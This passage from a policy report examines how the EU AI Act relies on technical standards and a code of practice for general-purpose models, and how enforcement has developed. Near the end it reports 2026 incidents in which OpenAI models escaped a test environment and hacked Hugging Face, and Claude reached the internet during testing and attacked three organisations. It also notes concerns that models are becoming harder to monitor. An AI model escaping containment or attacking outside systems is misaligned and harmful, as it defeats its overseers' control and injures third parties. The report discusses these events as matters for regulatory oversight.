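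Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to consider filling the gap itself, through guidelines or common specifications. It could define severity levels for infringements of different rights and combine them with likelihood, as in the matrix. It could then work with civil society on thresholds for particular rights and uses. They thought guidance from the Commission might carry the most legitimacy. Article 41 of the final Act allows common specifications, including where harmonised standards do too little to address fundamental rights.

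The Commission is more accountable than a private committee, since the European Parliament can question and dismiss it. It is less clear that the Commission has the expertise to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute essay had warned that governments tend to lack knowledge of both the technology and the interests of particular social groups.

The European Commission is confident that it can assess standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. But writing a threshold for discrimination is harder than finding fault with a draft, and the Commission lists in-house expertise in AI and standardisation, but not in equality law. It could get help from organisations such as Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, which already takes part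 in JTC 21's work.

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that a judge has to decide whether someone has violated a fundamental right, because the answer depends on the context. For example, a strength test that far fewer women than men pass may be justified for firefighters but not for office clerks, even if the gap in pass rates is the same. If they are right, more expertise would not help, because nobody can set the acceptable gap in advance.

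This argument is convincing against thresholds that declare a risk acceptable, but less so against Pouget and Zuhdi's 20 percent threshold, which would only start an investigation and leave the judgement to whoever carries it out. But the threshold's legal form matters, because common specifications, like harmonised standards, give a presumption of conformity. If the 20 percent figure were in a common specification, a company with a gap of 17 percent could claim that presumption, and a regulator would have to explain why 17 percent was too much. Guidelines create no such presumption, so they are probably the safer place for the threshold.

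BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes to solve the problem when lawmakers write the law. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, wants product laws to be substantive enough that standards bodies have little to interpret. It also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check that new proposals do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. This would leave the value judgements to elected politicians. But the proposal comes too late for the original AI Act, and politicians would also struggle to find one number that suits every kind of job.

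In February 2026 the European Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it could issue guidance to cover gaps caused by the delay. Under its checklist for assessing harmonised standards, the standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements. That is sensible if the aim is to keep political decisions away from a private committee, but it also makes it hard for JTC 21 to specify how much discrimination is too much. The Commission had no firm plan to specify this either.

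### Faster drafting and the demand for openness

CEN and CENELEC have decided to let successful drafts skip the formal vote, which makes the enquiry more important. The European Commission presents the enquiry as a safeguard for fundamental rights because anyone can comment on the draft. But comments can now be deferred to the next version, so an equality group could point out a flawed fairness test during the enquiry and the test could still gain legal effect.

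Finishing standards faster has a benefit, since people cannot rely on protections that lawmakers keep postponing for lack of standards. Losing the second vote probably matters little for a standard on record-keeping, but it matters more for one on risk management, where the disputes are partly about values. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But by then, companies may already have built products around the standard.

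The Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up European standard-setting could create the same tension in other fields. Small organisations already struggle to keep up with the work, and a faster process may give them even less time to find an expert and agree on a position.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, first asked the European Commission whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency "a key principle" for standards organisations. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

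The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the 2024 court ruling on access to harmonised standards therefore did not cover drafts or minutes, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that build AI.

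That last point is reasonable, but a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. The argument about legal status is less satisfying in practice, because by the time the public has a right to read the standard, the committee has already chosen between mean scores and pass rates, and the minutes that might explain the choice remain closed. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

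The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions, but they could still make a difference because most of the AI standards are unfinished.

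## General-purpose AI models and the code of practice

More and more developers start from a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and adapt it to one job. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, may not have trained the model inside it. In the third part of their 2024 article, Pouget and Zuhdi argue that general-purpose models fit product safety standards even worse than other AI does. They make three independent claims.

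### No intended use, harder tests and no agreed safeguards

Product safety standards assume that a product has an intended use, and the manufacturer assesses the risks of that use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse. GPT-4 was trained only to predict the next word of a text, yet people use it for a huge range of tasks. Software that gives advice on a few medical conditions has to meet different requirements from software that runs job interviews, and the same model can do both. Pouget and Zuhdi noticed that people had therefore focused on generic risks, such as hate speech or the leaking of personal data. Without a concrete scenario, it is hard to turn such risks into something an assessor can verify.

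The Act partly solves this problem. Once a company sells the model as part of a CV-sorting tool, the tool has an intended use, and Articles 9 to 15 apply to it as to any other high-risk system. But that doesn't address harms that involve no such product, for example, when someone asks a chatbot for help attacking a power grid.

The second claim is that general-purpose models are even harder to test than other neural networks. Their training data, which includes books, code, websites, images, audio and video, is far too large for anyone to inspect properly. Nearly identical questions can produce very different answers, and some answers are false but confidently worded. Without AI standards, regulators had still been able to judge medical devices that did one narrow task, but Pouget and Zuhdi doubted that they could do the same for a device built on a general-purpose model.

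The law requires "state of the art" safeguards, which the Commission says means well-established and proven techniques, not experimental ones. Pouget and Zuhdi questioned whether any such techniques were good enough for general-purpose models. Existing AI standards did not address these models directly, and the safety policies that leading companies submitted for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit showed no consensus on the right approach.

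This claim is probably the most serious one for a standards committee, which can narrow a standard's scope or add tests but can't write down a consensus that doesn't exist. But the claim is a little too broad, because some precautions, such as controlling who can copy a model's files, come from ordinary computer security and were well established long before GPT-4.

### What Pouget and Zuhdi wanted

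Pouget and Zuhdi still thought standards could help. They asked CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC to state whether and how their existing safety requirements apply to general-purpose models. A standard usually takes about three years to write, and often more than five to update, so they suggested technical reports as a quicker option. But a technical report provides only information, not requirements, so nobody could gain a presumption of conformity by following one.

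Pouget and Zuhdi's most practical recommendations concern "downstream" developers, who build products on another company's model. Safety standards generally assume that one developer controls the data, design and testing. A downstream developer controls much less, and it was unclear how far such a developer could fix a biased or unreliable model by training it further. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted a standard list of facts that model providers must disclose, including details of the training data, possible biases and measured performance. They also wanted guidelines to help downstream developers judge whether a model is suitable for a high-risk product.

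The idea comes from IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. A manufacturer that puts off-the-shelf or open-source software into a device must assess whether that software is safe to use in the device, starting with the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer has to add its own controls, risk analysis and tests.

The same approach would work reasonably well for the CV company. It could read the model provider's documentation, find nothing about bias in hiring, and run its own tests on CVs from men and women. But a language model lacks the definite specification that an off-the-shelf component usually has, such as "decodes this image format", which the manufacturer can test against. The provider may also update the model, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

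Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted the Commission to encourage CEN and CENELEC to work with the Frontier Model Forum, a group of a few leading AI companies, and the AI Alliance, which has a broader membership. They considered these groups' knowledge critical for writing viable standards. That is hard to dispute, but the collaboration would have given more influence to an industry that critics already considered too powerful in standard setting.

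### What the EU did instead

The final Act has two tiers of duties for model providers. Under Article 53, providers must generally document their models, inform downstream developers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

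The EU used a code of practice instead of standards to show providers how to comply. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53 and are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

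Carnegie does not appear to have published a paper on the final code, so the comparison here with Pouget and Zuhdi's recommendation is this report's own. The transparency chapter is close to what they recommended. It includes a standard form on which a provider records facts about its model, some for downstream developers and some only for the authorities. But it doesn't tell the CV company how to evaluate the model, so that half of the recommendation is unaddressed. AI companies commented on the drafts but did not write the text, so they had a weaker role than many companies have in a standards committee.

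### How the safety and security chapter works

A company that signs this chapter writes a "framework" explaining how it will manage systemic risks, then applies it to each model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose. The analysis therefore starts from a harm instead of an intended use, which avoids much of the first problem that Pouget and Zuhdi described.

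For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers based mainly on what the model can do. In a hypothetical example for cyberattacks, the lowest tier might cover models that can find known flaws in old software, the next tier models that can break into a small company's network without help, and the highest tier models that can do the same to a well-defended bank. The company says which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests underestimate what the model can do.

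The company then evaluates the model, for example by letting it attack a copy of a company network. The chapter generally also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, including for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. If the model reaches the bank tier, the company needs stronger precautions. It could train the model to refuse to help with such attacks, monitor how customers use it, or give access only to vetted security firms. It must also protect the model against theft. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company should not release the model.

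The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Later it must also report serious incidents. The public gets at most a summary of what the company reports.

The chapter's approach is much like the risk management that Pouget and Zuhdi described for machinery and medical devices, and it has the same main gap. A company decides what risk is acceptable and justifies the decision, but the chapter doesn't set the limit.

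The chapter also uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, whereas the Commission had used it for techniques that were already well established. This makes it easier to write a text before a consensus exists, but assessors are more likely to disagree about what counts as the forefront of research than about what most companies already do.

### A quicker text with a weaker legal effect

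The experts took about eight months to go from the first draft in November 2024 to the final text on 10 July 2025. They finished ten weeks after the Act's deadline, but in much less time than a standard takes to develop.

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Committees at CEN and CENELEC, by consensus |
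| Time | About eight months from first draft to final text | Usually about three years |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission |
| Legal effect | Helps a provider show compliance | Gives a presumption of conformity |
| Position for general-purpose models in October 2026 | In use | No request from the Commission |

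The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but by October 2026 the European Commission had requested none and presented the code as a comparable tool. Marcelin, of the European Parliament's research service, objects that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the code has good evidence that it complies, but the regulator doesn't have to start by assuming so.

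In practice the difference may be small. Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission also enforces these rules itself, and it would look odd if it punished a company for following a code it endorsed. The difference would matter more in court, because judges don't have to share the Commission's view of the code.

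### Settled practice and new risks

A good standard usually records what experienced practitioners already agree on. The risks of the most capable models are new and can change with the next release, and the companies that build the models know the most about them. A committee that waits for agreement may finish several model generations later, but if it doesn't wait, it may turn guesses into requirements that take years to correct.

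A good argument for starting with a code is that companies can try out the methods and report the results to the AI Office, which learns what works. A committee can later turn the reliable parts into a standard, but nothing guarantees that this will happen. Companies that are happy with the code have little reason to push for a more exact standard, and the Commission has not asked for one.

The case against the code is that it lets companies set their own risk thresholds. Suppose one company treats a model that can break into one bank as dangerous, while another reserves its highest cyber tier for models that can break into ten at once. The second company could accept a model that the first would consider dangerous, and both could say they had followed their frameworks. The AI Office can object to a weak framework, but it needs the expertise to recognize the weakness and enough information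 to prove it.

In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised the same problem in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance about evaluation results and computing power used. This ability seems more urgent than a harmonised standard, because even a precise threshold is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has crossed it.

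Companies have mostly complained that the code demands too much. xAI accepted the safety part but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

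Meta's objection is weaker because the code is voluntary. A company that thinks the code exceeds the law can decline to sign and, as the European Commission confirms, show compliance by other means. It would then have to build its own case and could expect more questions, but so would a company that chose not to follow harmonised standards. A provider that knows its own model well should be able to make that case.

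### Who signed, and what enforcement has followed

The Commission's list names 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gives a higher number for the first signatories, and it is unclear why the current list is shorter. Meta is not on the list, nor are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act's duties still apply to them if they offer their models in the EU.

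The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team for checking the work of companies that employ thousands.

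The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for downstream developers to report problems. The CV company can therefore complain to the AI Office if it can't get the information it needs from its model provider.

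Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, instead reports that the questions to more than 30 companies were about safety and that fines could reach 7 percent. Euractiv's version fits Mätzler's account better, and 7 percent is the Act's maximum fine for banned practices.

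Two incidents in the summer of 2026 presented the first hard case. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Pouget and Zuhdi had worried that tests would fail to predict how a model behaves in new situations, but they had not considered that the tests themselves could harm outsiders.

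OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code, including its commitments on loss of control. That shows that signing is weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't prove that either company broke the code, since a careful process can still miss something. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

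Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Independent scientists on the panel contributed some of the questions, which gives the AI Office expertise beyond its own staff. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

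On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 partly supports that view, because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office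 may have little power over a model that causes harm before its release, even if its provider has signed the code.
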